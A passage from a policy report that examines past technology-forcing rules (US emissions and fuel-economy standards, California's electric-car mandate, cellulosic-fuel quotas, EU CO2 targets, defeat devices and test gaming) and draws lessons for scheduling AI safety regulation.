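The state set a measurable target and gave carmakers plenty of warning, and General Motors had already shown a working prototype. But because of their batteries, the electric cars of the 1990s had a short range and cost far more to build than ordinary cars. Carmakers couldn't solve this by redesigning the rest of the vehicle.

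In 1996, California regulators dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% target for 2003. In 1998, they let companies meet more than half of that target with extremely clean gasoline cars, and in 2001 they let hybrids count for more of it. A court blocked the rule in 2002 after carmakers sued. In 2003, regulators rewrote it again and let companies build a small number of fuel-cell cars instead. Plug-in cars didn't reach 10% of the state's new-car sales until about 2021.

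The mandate did have useful by-products. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso credit it with encouraging battery research and "super ultra-low emission" vehicles, including hybrids. Regulators' concessions helped by giving companies a reason to sell these cars while batteries remained inadequate. But the mandate doesn't deserve all the credit. Toyota launched its Prius hybrid in Japan in 1997, where California's rule didn't apply, and much of the later progress in batteries came from makers of portable electronics.

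One can read the same record as a success, since a target that looked absurd in 1998 seems only early now, and carmakers might have done less research without it. But a legislature that needed a working safeguard by 2003 would have been in serious trouble. By-products are a good result for an environmental policy that can wait, but they are much less useful if a developer is about to train a dangerous model.

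### A schedule for a fuel that hardly existed

In 2007, Congress tried the same thing with cellulosic biofuel, which comes from grass, wood and crop waste instead of corn. It scheduled 100 million gallons for 2010, 250 million for 2011 and 500 million for 2012, with yearly increases to 16 billion gallons in 2022. Oil refiners and importers had to buy their share of the fuel.

Companies had made the fuel in pilot plants, but nobody in the US produced it commercially. The law therefore required the EPA to lower each year's requirement if it expected production to fall short. For 2010 to 2012, the agency required between five and about ten million gallons a year. Producers made no qualifying fuel in the first two years and only about 20,000 gallons in the third.

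Because the fuel didn't exist, the refiners had to buy credits from the government at roughly a dollar a gallon, and they sued. In January 2013, the court of appeals in Washington struck down the requirement for 2012. The EPA had deliberately favored optimistic projections to encourage the industry, and the judges held that it had to aim for accuracy. They pointed out that the refiners, as mere customers, had little power to make cellulosic producers succeed.

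That ruling describes a flaw in the law's design. A carmaker that feared the 1975 deadline could assign engineers to the problem, work with Engelhard or try another engine. A refiner could build its own biofuel plant, but most found it simpler to buy credits. The penalty was also too small to change that decision, partly because the requirement shrank whenever producers fell behind.

In 2022, the US produced about 4% of the scheduled 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel. Nearly all of this was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the EPA had decided to count as cellulosic fuel, rather than the liquid fuel Congress had in mind. Cheaper oil and the financial crisis had made it harder to raise money for new plants, but they can't fully explain such a large shortfall. Companies had also underestimated how hard it is to turn tons of dirty, variable plant material into fuel at a reasonable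 price.

### What separates the cases

| Rule | State of the technology when announced | Who could supply it | What happened to companies that missed the date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Certified catalysts; too short-lived for the new limits | Catalyst makers and carmakers | Short delays, with interim limits | Converters in 1975; full limits 5 to 18 years late |
| Passive restraints, 1970 | Working airbags, little road experience | Parts makers and carmakers | Agency postponed or rewrote the rule | Standard equipment about 15 years late |
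| Sulfur rules, 1971 and 1979 | Early scrubbers | Equipment makers | New plants couldn't legally run without controls | Cheaper scrubbers; better removal after 1990 |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Working cars, inadequate batteries | Battery makers and carmakers | Regulators changed the target | Hybrids and very clean gasoline cars |
| Cellulosic fuel, 2007 | Pilot plants | New fuel companies | Refiners bought cheap credits | About 4% of the 2022 target |

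The most important factor seems to be how close the technology already was to being ready. The two rules that missed by the widest margin each required a large fall in cost as well as a working device. Congress took a real risk in 1970, but independent companies had been offering catalysts for six years, and the remaining problems were durability and mass production. Engineers could test a converter, see why it failed and try again within months, whereas that cycle takes much longer for a new battery chemistry or a biofuel plant.

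A technology looks closer in hindsight, once somebody has built it. In 1972, with one successful car in 500, a cautious observer could have expected the converter to fail. The better evidence at the time came from outside suppliers, who said the limits were achievable and could show test results. They gave officials a second opinion, but their optimism isn't proof, because they had products to sell. Biofuel producers were also optimistic and also stood to gain from a mandate.

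The penalty is only part of the explanation. Carmakers faced an enormous threat, the closure of their industry, but it was barely believable. The credits for refiners were more believable, but they were cheap. A requirement that was weakened somewhat under pressure but not dropped seems to have worked in 1975. It also helped that some companies were better prepared than others. If General Motors could comply with 93% of its sales, Chrysler couldn't credibly argue that compliance was impossible for everyone.

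Five well-known cases can't settle how often such laws work, because researchers tend to study the famous successes and failures. The cases are also a poor guide to AI, because regulators could measure the result in each one: grams of pollutant, injuries to a crash dummy, tons of sulfur, electric cars sold and gallons of fuel. None of these laws tried to force a technology whose success nobody knew how to measure, so the cases don't show whether a schedule can work without such a measure.

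For AI, the closest match to the catalytic converter in 1970 would be a safeguard that outside companies can already demonstrate but developers haven't widely adopted. Some security measures and monitoring tools may qualify, and a legislature could test them against realistic break-ins before choosing a date. A convincing safety case for a highly capable model is much further away. If Westover's doubts are justified, a 2030 deadline for one would rest on less evidence of feasibility than California's electric-car mandate did, since a drivable prototype already existed in 1990.

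## Did announced standards survive lobbying?

A limit announced years ahead gives companies time to develop what it requires, but also time to persuade the government to drop it. Companies that pay for compliance early have a reason to defend the limit. Rules on cars' fuel economy and carbon dioxide have a long record of both kinds of lobbying, because governments in the US and Europe have announced, weakened and restored them since 1975.

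### A four-year retreat in the 1980s

After the oil embargo of 1973–74, Congress required each company's new cars to average 18 miles per gallon in model year 1978, rising to 20 in 1980 and 27.5 in 1985. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also issued the airbag rule, set the steps for the years between. The early steps were fairly easy to meet because gasoline was expensive and buyers wanted small cars. By 1985, gasoline was cheaper, and General Motors and Ford were selling too many large cars to comply.

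The fine was $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. With the standard at 27.5, a company that sold three million cars averaging 26 miles per gallon would owe $225 million a year. General Motors and Ford asked for a lower standard and warned of plant closures. NHTSA lowered it to 26 for 1986 through 1988, the lowest level it could choose without going back to Congress, and to 26.5 for 1989.

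Chrysler opposed the change. It had spent heavily on small front-wheel-drive cars and expected to comply, so the relief helped only its larger rivals. Judge Leventhal had worried in 1973 that this kind of relief would be unfair to whichever company had prepared best.

The standard returned to 27.5 mpg in 1990, but Congress hadn't scheduled any further increases. It stayed there until 2010, and for several years from 1996 Congress used its annual spending bills to forbid NHTSA to raise it. Lobbying lowered the last scheduled step by about 5% for four years, but when further steps were left to later judgment, the standard for cars didn't rise for two decades. This was partly because gasoline was cheap in the 1990s, so few voters cared about fuel economy.

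### Five targets in thirteen years

In 2012, the Obama administration announced fuel-economy and greenhouse-gas standards for model years up to 2025. Thirteen carmakers had endorsed the plan in advance, partly because it included a mid-term review that could change the standards for later years. By law, NHTSA can set fuel-economy standards for only five years at a time, so its standards for 2022 to 2025 were provisional, but the EPA's matching greenhouse-gas limits were binding.

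The EPA finished its review early, in January 2017, and kept its limits. The carmakers' main trade group asked the incoming Trump administration to reopen the review. The administration did, and in 2018 it proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level. The freeze went further than many carmakers wanted, and 17 of them asked for a compromise in 2019 because they feared years of lawsuits and separate rules in California.

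The 2020 final rule required improvements of 1.5% a year instead of about 5%. It replaced the standards for 2017 to 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Final Rule*.

Under President Biden, NHTSA raised the standards by 8% a year for 2024 and 2025 and by 10% for 2026. In 2024, it extended the schedule to 2031, but the new standards were weaker than the 58 miles per gallon by 2032 it had proposed, according to the car-parts publication SEMA News. The second Trump administration then proposed much lower standards in NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025).

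| Year announced | Average for new vehicles (miles per gallon) | Model year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 49 (provisional) | 2025 |
| 2020 | About 40 | 2026 |
| 2022 | About 49 | 2026 |
| 2024 | About 50.4 | 2031 |
| 2025 (proposal) | 34.5 | 2031 |

These averages are forecasts, because each company's requirement depends on the size of the vehicles it sells. By 2024, the forecast for 2026 had fallen from 49 to about 47, although the rule had not changed.

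The 2022 rule restored the 2012 goal about a year late. The 2025 proposal would abandon that goal and set a 2031 requirement below the 39.1 miles per gallon in force in mid-2025 (Claims Journal, *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority*, 2025). It would also relax requirements retroactively from model year 2022, including for cars that had already been on the road for years.

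NHTSA argues in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Key Step* that Biden officials broke the law by considering electric vehicles when they set fuel economy standards. The US Department of Transportation also says that cheaper new cars would let more families replace older, less safe ones.

The final rule cleared White House review on 12 August 2026, according to *Final CAFE redo coming soon* (Chemnick, 2026). A later list of federal rules, PolicyRisk's *Government Ditches EV Dreams for Crappier Gas Mileage by 2031* (2026), includes a document with the same title as the rule, so the agency has probably issued it since.

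Congress had already removed most of companies' reason to comply in July 2025, when it set the fine for missing the standards to zero in a budget law. General Motors had paid $128.2 million in fines for model years 2016 and 2017. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, and the trade group for the three Detroit carmakers supported the Senate's relief proposal, Claims Journal reported. The budget law didn't change any date in the schedule, so companies still legally had to meet their 2031 targets.

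### California and the federal greenhouse gas rules

California can set stricter emissions limits for cars than the federal government if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy those limits. Its latest schedule required zero-emission cars and some plug-in hybrids to make up 35% of new-car sales in model year 2026 and 100% in 2035. Eleven other states adopted it.

By spring 2025, sales in most of these states were far below 35%. The governors of Maryland and Vermont, who supported the policy, postponed enforcement. Carmakers asked Congress to step in, and General Motors emailed its office staff urging them to contact their senators.

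Congress overturned three California waivers using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn recent federal rules. Two of its own advisers, the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian, had concluded that a waiver wasn't a rule. Republicans passed the resolutions anyway, and President Trump signed them in June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day. The Act also forbids agencies to reissue a rule in substantially the same form, so a future EPA that supports the waivers may not be able to grant them again.

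On 12 February 2026, the EPA went further and withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on those gases. It also repealed the limits. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the decision in March. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

Some of the delay comes from the challengers. Menton (2026), a blogger who opposes the endangerment finding, reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that on 29 July about 20 states, several cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. As Jones points out, the challenge doesn't settle which requirements would apply if the states won. A carmaker designing a 2030 model can't work out its limit even if it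 predicts the ruling correctly.

### Europe's 2035 target

In October 2022, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed that new cars would have to emit 55% less carbon dioxide by 2030 than in 2021, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement with EU Council over CO2 emissions for new cars* reported. The cut would reach 100% by 2035, which would in effect end sales of new gasoline and diesel cars.

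An earlier step, a 15% cut, applied from 2025. As it took effect, carmakers warned of billions of euros in fines. In May 2025, the European Parliament voted by 458 to 101 to let companies average their emissions over 2025, 2026 and 2027, according to its *CO2 emissions* (2025).

Suppose a company sells a million cars a year and has a limit of 94 grams per kilometer. If its cars average 100 grams in 2025, it owes €570 million at the EU rate of €95 per gram per car. If emissions are averaged over 2025 to 2027, it owes nothing as long as it gets down to 94 grams in 2026 and 88 in 2027. It still has to make the same total reduction, but it has until the end of 2027 to ask for another change.

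In December 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed lowering the 2035 target to 90%. Companies would have to offset the remaining 10% with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU, biofuels or e-fuels (fuels made with electricity), according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*.

This didn't satisfy the target's opponents. Peter Liese, a German member of the Parliament's largest party group, said the "ban" on new combustion engines must be "abolished", Argus Media reported. Seven governments defended the targets in June, according to Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026).

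France and Germany had blocked each other for months. In October, Germany got the looser car rules it wanted in exchange for the strict "Buy European" rules in public purchasing that France wanted, according to press reports cited by Amelang (2026) in *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*. The deal kept the 90% cut but dropped the duty to offset the rest, according to Euronews' *France and Germany deal links 2035 car rules to 'Made in Europe'* (2026). The target was easy to trade for something France wanted now because it was still nine years away.

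In November, Parliament's environment committee voted for an 87.5% cut in car CO2 emissions, plus steel credits worth another 7.5% (Blenkinsop, *European lawmakers push to weaken car CO2 emissions targets*, 2026). Its plan for vans called for only an 80% cut by 2035 (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026).

Ireland, chairing the governments' talks, offered a draft close to the Franco-German deal on 5 December. The draft would also let 4% of a company's vehicles run only on sustainable fuels and give companies longer to meet key targets, according to Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*.

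| Version of the 2035 target for cars | Cut in exhaust emissions | Offsets required or allowed | Emissions left after offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in 2022 | 100% | None | None |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | 10%, required | None |
| Parliament's committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | 7.5%, allowed | 5% |
| Irish draft, December 2026 | 90% | None | 10% |

Under a 90% target, one new car in ten could emit as much as the average 2021 car, or three in ten could emit a third as much, if the rest emitted nothing. New cars' average emissions would still have to fall by 78% between 2030 and 2035, so most of the last planned cut would remain.

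*EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (Euronews, 7 December 2026) reported that ending the offset duty was still a plan. National ambassadors were due to discuss the Irish draft on 9 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote that month. National governments and Parliament would then negotiate, so the 100% target was still law.

### Companies that defend a rule

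Parts makers often want stricter rules than carmakers do. In 2018, the trade associations for emission-control makers and for the wider parts industry opposed the proposed freeze on fuel economy standards. Their members had developed products for the 2012 schedule, and the associations warned that a freeze would send investment abroad. The final rule was a little stricter than a freeze but much weaker than the 2012 schedule.

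Companies that comply early can also profit when rivals miss their targets. Tesla sells credits to carmakers that fall short, and a credit is worth more when the fine is higher. In 2021, Tesla urged a federal appeals court to let a delayed increase in the fines take effect, arguing that the delay reduced the value of its credits. NHTSA restored the increase in 2022, but Congress set the fine to zero in 2025.

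European companies made a similar argument in September 2025. Volvo Cars and Polestar joined more than 150 signatories, many from the electric-car business, in asking the Commission to keep the 100% target. The Commission did not keep it, but wanted to cap the use of credits "to preserve investments in the zero-emission value-chain", as quoted in EESC (2026), an opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU.

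In 2012, truck makers successfully sued the EPA over a rule that let a competitor exceed a scheduled pollution limit. The limit, on nitrogen oxides from diesel trucks, had taken full effect in 2010 under a schedule the EPA announced in 2001. Most companies complied by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. Navistar bet on a different method, which failed to reach the limit. When the compliance credits that had let it keep selling its engines were running out, the EPA hurriedly issued a rule that let it continue for a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. Several rivals, including Mack and Daimler, sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule in June 2012 because the EPA had skipped the usual public consultation. Within weeks, Navistar announced that it would adopt its competitors' technology.

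Those rivals were in a much stronger position than Chrysler had been in the 1980s. Only one company needed relief from the diesel limit, and most of the industry had paid to comply. Chrysler was up against two larger companies, each of which could tell Congress that it employed far more workers. A company that invests early in compliance therefore seems most useful in defending a rule when many others have also invested, or when it can win in court.

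Past investment doesn't guarantee that a company will keep supporting a standard, either. In 2021, General Motors said it aimed to stop selling gasoline cars by 2035, the year California's governor had already chosen for ending sales of new ones. It had spent billions on electric cars by 2025, but it was lobbying against California's rule because they were selling more slowly than it had expected. It preferred to decide for itself how many electric cars to build each year.

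### Do dates attract opposition?

Announced dates clearly affect when companies lobby. General Motors and Ford asked for relief as the 27.5 mpg standard took effect, and European carmakers did so as the 2025 target arrived. The dates explain the larger American reversals less well, since those of 2017–20, 2021–22 and 2025–26 each followed a change of party in the White House.

Governments also repeal rules that have no schedule. The EPA's 2009 finding contained no tightening dates. In 2017, Congress overturned more than a dozen recent rules under the Congressional Review Act, including one that protected internet customers' privacy. Most of those rules didn't tighten over time. Governments have also kept some long schedules. The second stage of the 1990 limits on sulfur from power plants began on time in 2000, and the Bush administration kept the 2001 diesel rule it inherited from the Clinton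 administration.

These famous cases aren't enough to estimate whether naming a date makes a rollback more likely. That would require a large sample of similar rules, with and without schedules. The cases do count against the strong claim that setting a schedule is enough to prevent changes to it, because carmakers and sympathetic officials repeatedly secured the votes or legal authority to change one.

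A longer schedule spans more elections, and each could bring in an administration hostile to the rule. If the chance of that is even at each presidential election, a schedule that spans one election has a 50% chance of avoiding such an administration, while a schedule that spans three has a 12.5% chance. An AI law passed in 2027 with steps up to 2030 would span only the 2028 presidential election. Its political risk would be much lower than that of the 2012 fuel economy plan, though that plan gave carmakers more time to prepare.

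### Delay and abandonment

A standard is delayed if only its date moves, and abandoned if the requirement is removed or left with no date or penalty. The retreat of 1986 to 1989 was a delay, because the 27.5 standard came back. Europe's averaging rule has also been a delay so far. The weaker 2035 target would be neither, because it would keep the date but reduce the requirement.

Abandonment is harder to distinguish from delay while it is happening. In 2020, the Trump administration's fuel economy rule looked like the end of the 2012 schedule, but two years later it looked like a short delay. The 2025 changes go further, because Congress removed the penalty and the EPA withdrew its legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases. Even these could turn out to be delays if a court or a later Congress reverses them.

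Delaying a pollution standard does much less harm than abandoning it. A four-year delay means four model years of dirtier cars, which buyers then gradually replace. For AI, a delay could do nearly as much harm as abandonment if a dangerous model arrives before the safeguard. The best models score 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the recent rate of improvement is 14 points a year. At that rate, a delay as long as the four years General Motors and Ford gained would take the best models to 230, well beyond the roughly 210 at which AI outperforms top experts in the AI Futures Project's model.

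### What happened to the investment

After the government delayed or lowered a standard, carmakers kept using much of the technology they had already developed. American-made cars averaged about 26 miles per gallon in 1985 and about 27 in 1988, although the fuel-economy standard had fallen in between. The engines and lighter bodies were already in production, and making the cars less efficient would have cost money. In the 1970s, carmakers also went ahead with catalytic converters after the government postponed the full emissions limits.

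The 2020 rollback also did less damage than its critics feared. The average real-world fuel economy of new American vehicles rose from 25.4 miles per gallon in 2020 to 27.1 in 2023, partly because sales of electric cars grew. Carmakers had other reasons to keep improving fuel economy, including stricter rules in Europe, competition from Tesla and the chance that a new president would restore the old standards.

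Investment fared worse after 2025. Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion in December 2025 as it canceled electric models, and General Motors recorded more than $7 billion in charges over a few months. The effect of the weaker standards is hard to isolate because a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 per electric car had ended in September 2025 and demand was already below the companies' forecasts. Ford planned to use a battery factory in Kentucky to make storage for the power grid instead, so not all of its spending was wasted.

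Keeping a standard in force doesn't necessarily save the investment either. Ford spent about $2 billion converting its Cologne plant to electric cars, yet it has announced that it will stop making cars in Germany in mid-2028, Income Magazine reports. The 100% target was still law at the time. Ford blamed energy costs, wages and burdensome regulation.

An AI developer would probably keep some safeguards and drop others after a standard was rolled back. Stronger locks on data centers would cost little to leave in place, and the developer's researchers would still know how to find hidden flaws in a model. But auditors and chips reserved for safety research cost money every year, and the developer could dismiss the auditors and reassign the chips within weeks.

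## How firms gamed tightening standards

Even a standard that survives every attempt to repeal it can achieve little if companies game it. Engine makers have tuned vehicles to the official test, and carmakers have made cars heavier to qualify for a weaker limit. Truck buyers have rushed to order before a new limit took effect. Economists also worry that companies hide what they can do so that the next limit is easier to meet.

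### Clean only during the test

In October 1998, seven companies that made 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the US agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges of illegal pollution. The government accused them of selling 1.3 million engines with "defeat devices", software that weakened the pollution controls during highway driving. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the limit on the highway. The excess emissions in 1998 alone came to 1.3 million tons, or 6% of that year's nitrogen oxides from cars, trucks and industry.

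The companies continued to deny breaking the law, and Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported their complaint that the agency had known about the test. The whole settlement cost them only about $770 per engine. About $64 of that went to a fine, which totaled $83.4 million, and the rest went to cleaner engines, repairs and research. In 2012, the EPA was willing to let Navistar openly exceed a limit if it paid up to $1,919 per engine. The 1998 settlement evidently didn't deter everyone, since Cummins, another of the seven, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over defeat devices, Local News Matters reported.

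In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that could recognize an emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

### Europe's fuel gap

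Carmakers can also exploit a test without using a defeat device. The EU announced its first binding limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions in 2007 and phased them in from 2012 to 2015. It judged compliance by a laboratory test in which a driver runs the car on rollers, following a set pattern of speeds. The testing companies depended on carmakers for their income, and the rules didn't clearly forbid preparing the car specially for the test, such as by removing optional equipment.

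In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) compared official laboratory results with fuel-card records from about 266,000 Dutch drivers. Cars released in the late 1990s used around 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

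Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven wastefully. That would explain a large gap but not a growing one, unless their habits had changed. The gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points when Reynaert and Sallee controlled for factors such as car model, distance driven and the date of each trip. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, considers the fuel-card data a good representation of the country's cars.

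The timing suggests that regulation caused most of the change. Carmakers had already used the same test for consumer labels for about a decade, during which the gap was fairly stable. It widened once limits and taxes depended on the result. Several countries introduced carbon-based car taxes between 2008 and 2010, so the data can't separate their effect from that of the EU limits. Every large carmaker's gap grew, and competition probably helped spread the practice. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a limit roughly triples what a company gains by gaming the test when its rivals are honest.

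Car buyers seem to have gained as well. A carmaker complying honestly would have had to raise the prices of less efficient cars to steer buyers toward more efficient ones. Inflated ratings can lead people to choose the wrong car and spend more on fuel than they expected, but in most of the simulations, avoiding the price rises was worth far more to buyers than accurate information. The gaming harmed everyone affected by climate change. The lost emissions reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014 at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, which implies about 30 million tons a year.

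The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found a similar gap in a separate data series. According to its *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2024), the official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometer between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by 10. About 64% of the official reduction therefore did not occur on the road, almost exactly the share in the Dutch study.

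The standard still led to some better technology. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert attributes a 14% drop in official emissions to a mix of better technology and gaming, rather than simply to carmakers selling smaller cars.

The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, when ICCT put the gap between claimed and actual CO2 emissions at 42%. Russel (2024) reported in *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim* that the gap was 8% in 2018 but had grown to 14.1% by 2022. The better test evidently helped a great deal, but it began to lose accuracy within a few years.

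Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry fuel meters. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026) used readings from about eight million cars. It found that plug-in hybrids' emissions in 2023 were 400% above their official values, up from 265% in 2021, EVMagz reported. The gap exists mostly because the official formula assumes that people drive on battery power much more than they do. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027, but a draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). Carmakers can therefore get relief without a change to the limit if they persuade politicians to keep a generous formula.

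### Buying before the deadline

The EPA's 2007 diesel standard cut the limit on soot from new truck engines by 90%. The agency expected this to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted $7,000 to $10,000. Trucking companies also didn't know how reliable the new equipment would be. A company that planned to replace a truck in 2008 could avoid the higher price and the uncertainty by buying in 2006 instead. Customers, rather than manufacturers, used this legal way around the standard.

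Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for such a rush in monthly US truck sales from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from economic output, oil prices, the year and the season, then compared the predictions with actual sales. Buyers bought about 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before the standard and about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer in the seven months after it. Sales averaged 14,367 trucks a month.

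The rush therefore came to roughly 30,000 trucks, or two months' normal sales. It put about as many dirtier trucks on the road as postponing the standard by two months would have. But the extra trucks also made freight cheaper to haul, which pushed the oldest and dirtiest trucks into retirement sooner.

The exact size of the rush to buy early is uncertain. Oil prices were changing sharply at the time, and estimates using other period lengths range from 2,200 to 7,400 extra trucks a month. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also date the standard to July 2007, but in March of that year Smith and Lockridge (2007), in *2007 Truck Market*, were already describing a rush in 2006. Industry analysts put that rush at about 55,000 trucks, while a survey cited by NADA, a car and truck dealers' association, gives 104,077. ERM (2022), a consultancy, found no sign of early buying in manufacturing employment,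 but employment is an imprecise measure because factories can meet a short rush with overtime.

Not every deadline causes a rush. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no rush as strong around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, which mostly required familiar technology. However, Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20 to 23% in the six months before the 2002 deadline. That deadline existed only because the 1998 settlement, which punished firms for one kind of gaming, had brought the 2004 standard forward, so the settlement may have led to another kind of gaming.

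Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing standards in or giving credit for early compliance. If a standard adds $10,000 to the price of a truck overnight, it may be worth a buyer's while to purchase a year early. If it adds $2,000 a year for five years, the buyer gains much less by beating any one date. This is an advantage of schedules with many small steps, such as Tier 3's annual cuts.

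### Heavier cars for an easier limit

Many standards are weaker for some products than for others. Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight class, with weaker targets for heavier cars. Suppose cars under 1,200 kilograms must get 19 kilometers per liter, and cars of 1,200 kilograms or more only 17. A car that weighs 1,190 kilograms and gets 17.5 misses its target. Its maker can comply by redesigning the engine, or by adding ten kilograms so that the car qualifies for the lower target.

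Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found many more Japanese cars just above the weight steps than a smooth distribution would contain. From the size of these clusters, they estimated that carmakers had made 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated the cost of the extra danger at $1 billion a year.

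A limit that varies with a car's weight may secure the same total saving at lower cost, because a uniform limit can be cheap for a maker of small cars and very expensive for a maker of large ones. Letting companies trade credits does this better, because nobody has to change a car's weight to benefit. In theory, the distortion from a sliding limit depends on how easily companies can change the characteristic that sets the limit.

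The same applies to exemptions for small companies, though the evidence Ito and Sallee cite is mixed. Some livestock farms stayed small to avoid federal regulation. Under the Clean Air Act, polluting companies moved to less regulated counties, but researchers didn't find that they limited their size to escape the rules.

### Hiding an improvement

The ratchet effect was a familiar problem in Soviet factories, where a manager who beat this year's production target got a bonus and a higher target next year. Martin Weitzman analyzed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version of his model, the manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, and the planner adds a share λ of any excess to the next target. If the manager's interest rate is *r*, one extra unit is really worth

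b × r / (r + λ)

With an interest rate of 10% and half of any excess added to the next target, the bonus is worth only a sixth of its face value, because the higher targets that follow reduce later bonuses.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed formula. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who doesn't know how efficient a firm is and revises the firm's incentives after seeing what it does. An efficient firm may then imitate an inefficient one. The planner can offer a larger reward at the start to get the firm to reveal that it is efficient, but this is expensive.

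An AI regulator could create the same problem. Suppose the law requires monitoring that catches 80% of attempts to misuse a model. A developer discovers how to catch 90% at no extra cost, and using the method openly in the first year would win it $10 million in business from cautious customers. At the end of that year, the regulator will set the next requirement five percentage points above the best result anyone has shown.

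If the developer shows 90%, it will have to reach 95% the following year, which costs $40 million. If it stays at 80%, the requirement rises only to 85%, which it can meet at no cost using the method it has been hiding. The table compares this with two other situations.

| Developer's result over two years ($ million) | Next requirement follows the best result; rival shows 80% | Next requirement follows the best result; rival shows 90% | Requirement of 95% fixed in advance |
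|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the improvement | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Hides the improvement | 0 | −40 | −40 |

When the 95% requirement is fixed in advance, the developer has to pay the $40 million whether or not it reveals its improvement, so it might as well reveal it and earn the $10 million. It has a reason to hide the improvement only if hiding it could keep the requirement lower. Even then, a competitor might reveal an equally good method, and the developer will reveal its own if it thinks the chance of this is above 75%.

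If the firm hides the improvement, the public faces twice as many successful attempts at misuse in the first year and three times as many in the second. The fixed requirement avoids this, but the regulator has to guess in advance that 95% is achievable.

### When a firm wants a stricter standard

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled companies that choose how much to spend on cleaner technology, knowing that the regulator will look at the results before setting the final standard. More innovation leads to a stricter standard, which discourages a monopolist from innovating. But a company with competitors may welcome a stricter standard if it raises their costs more than its own.

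In Puller's main example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance. The regulation then achieves 83% of its greatest possible benefit, compared with 98% if the regulator commits. With two companies, the figures are 99% without commitment and 100% with it. Both companies keep innovating because if one stopped, the other could move ahead and prompt the regulator to set a standard that favors the leader. When one company's compliance costs are moderately higher than the other's, the lower-cost company can innovate more without commitment than with it.

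Puller gives two real examples. DuPont spent more than $400 million developing substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then supported an international treaty to phase those chemicals out while its smaller competitors had no substitutes ready. In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California's regulators that a cleaner gasoline would be fairly cheap to make. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's research, and Unocal later revealed that it had patented the fuel. Courts let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon from competitors that infringed the patent. California got cleaner gasoline, but a company that supplies the evidence for a standard can shape it to its own advantage.

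Firms lose the incentive to innovate if rivals can easily copy the results. In Puller's example, neither company does any research once 80% of each invention leaks to the other, though he warns that such results depend heavily on the formulas and numbers he chose. His companies can also meet any standard without inventing anything if they spend enough, so regulation still achieves 83% of its possible benefit when the monopolist does no research. An AI safety standard might require something that no company can yet do at any price, in which case a lack of research would do much more harm.

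### A cut measured from an inflated start

A fixed schedule removes the motive to hide good results only if companies can't influence the numbers in it. In 2017, the European Commission proposed that carmakers cut their emissions by 15% from their 2021 level by 2025. Carmakers would therefore benefit from high official emissions in 2021, as long as they met that year's separate limit, which still relied on the old test.

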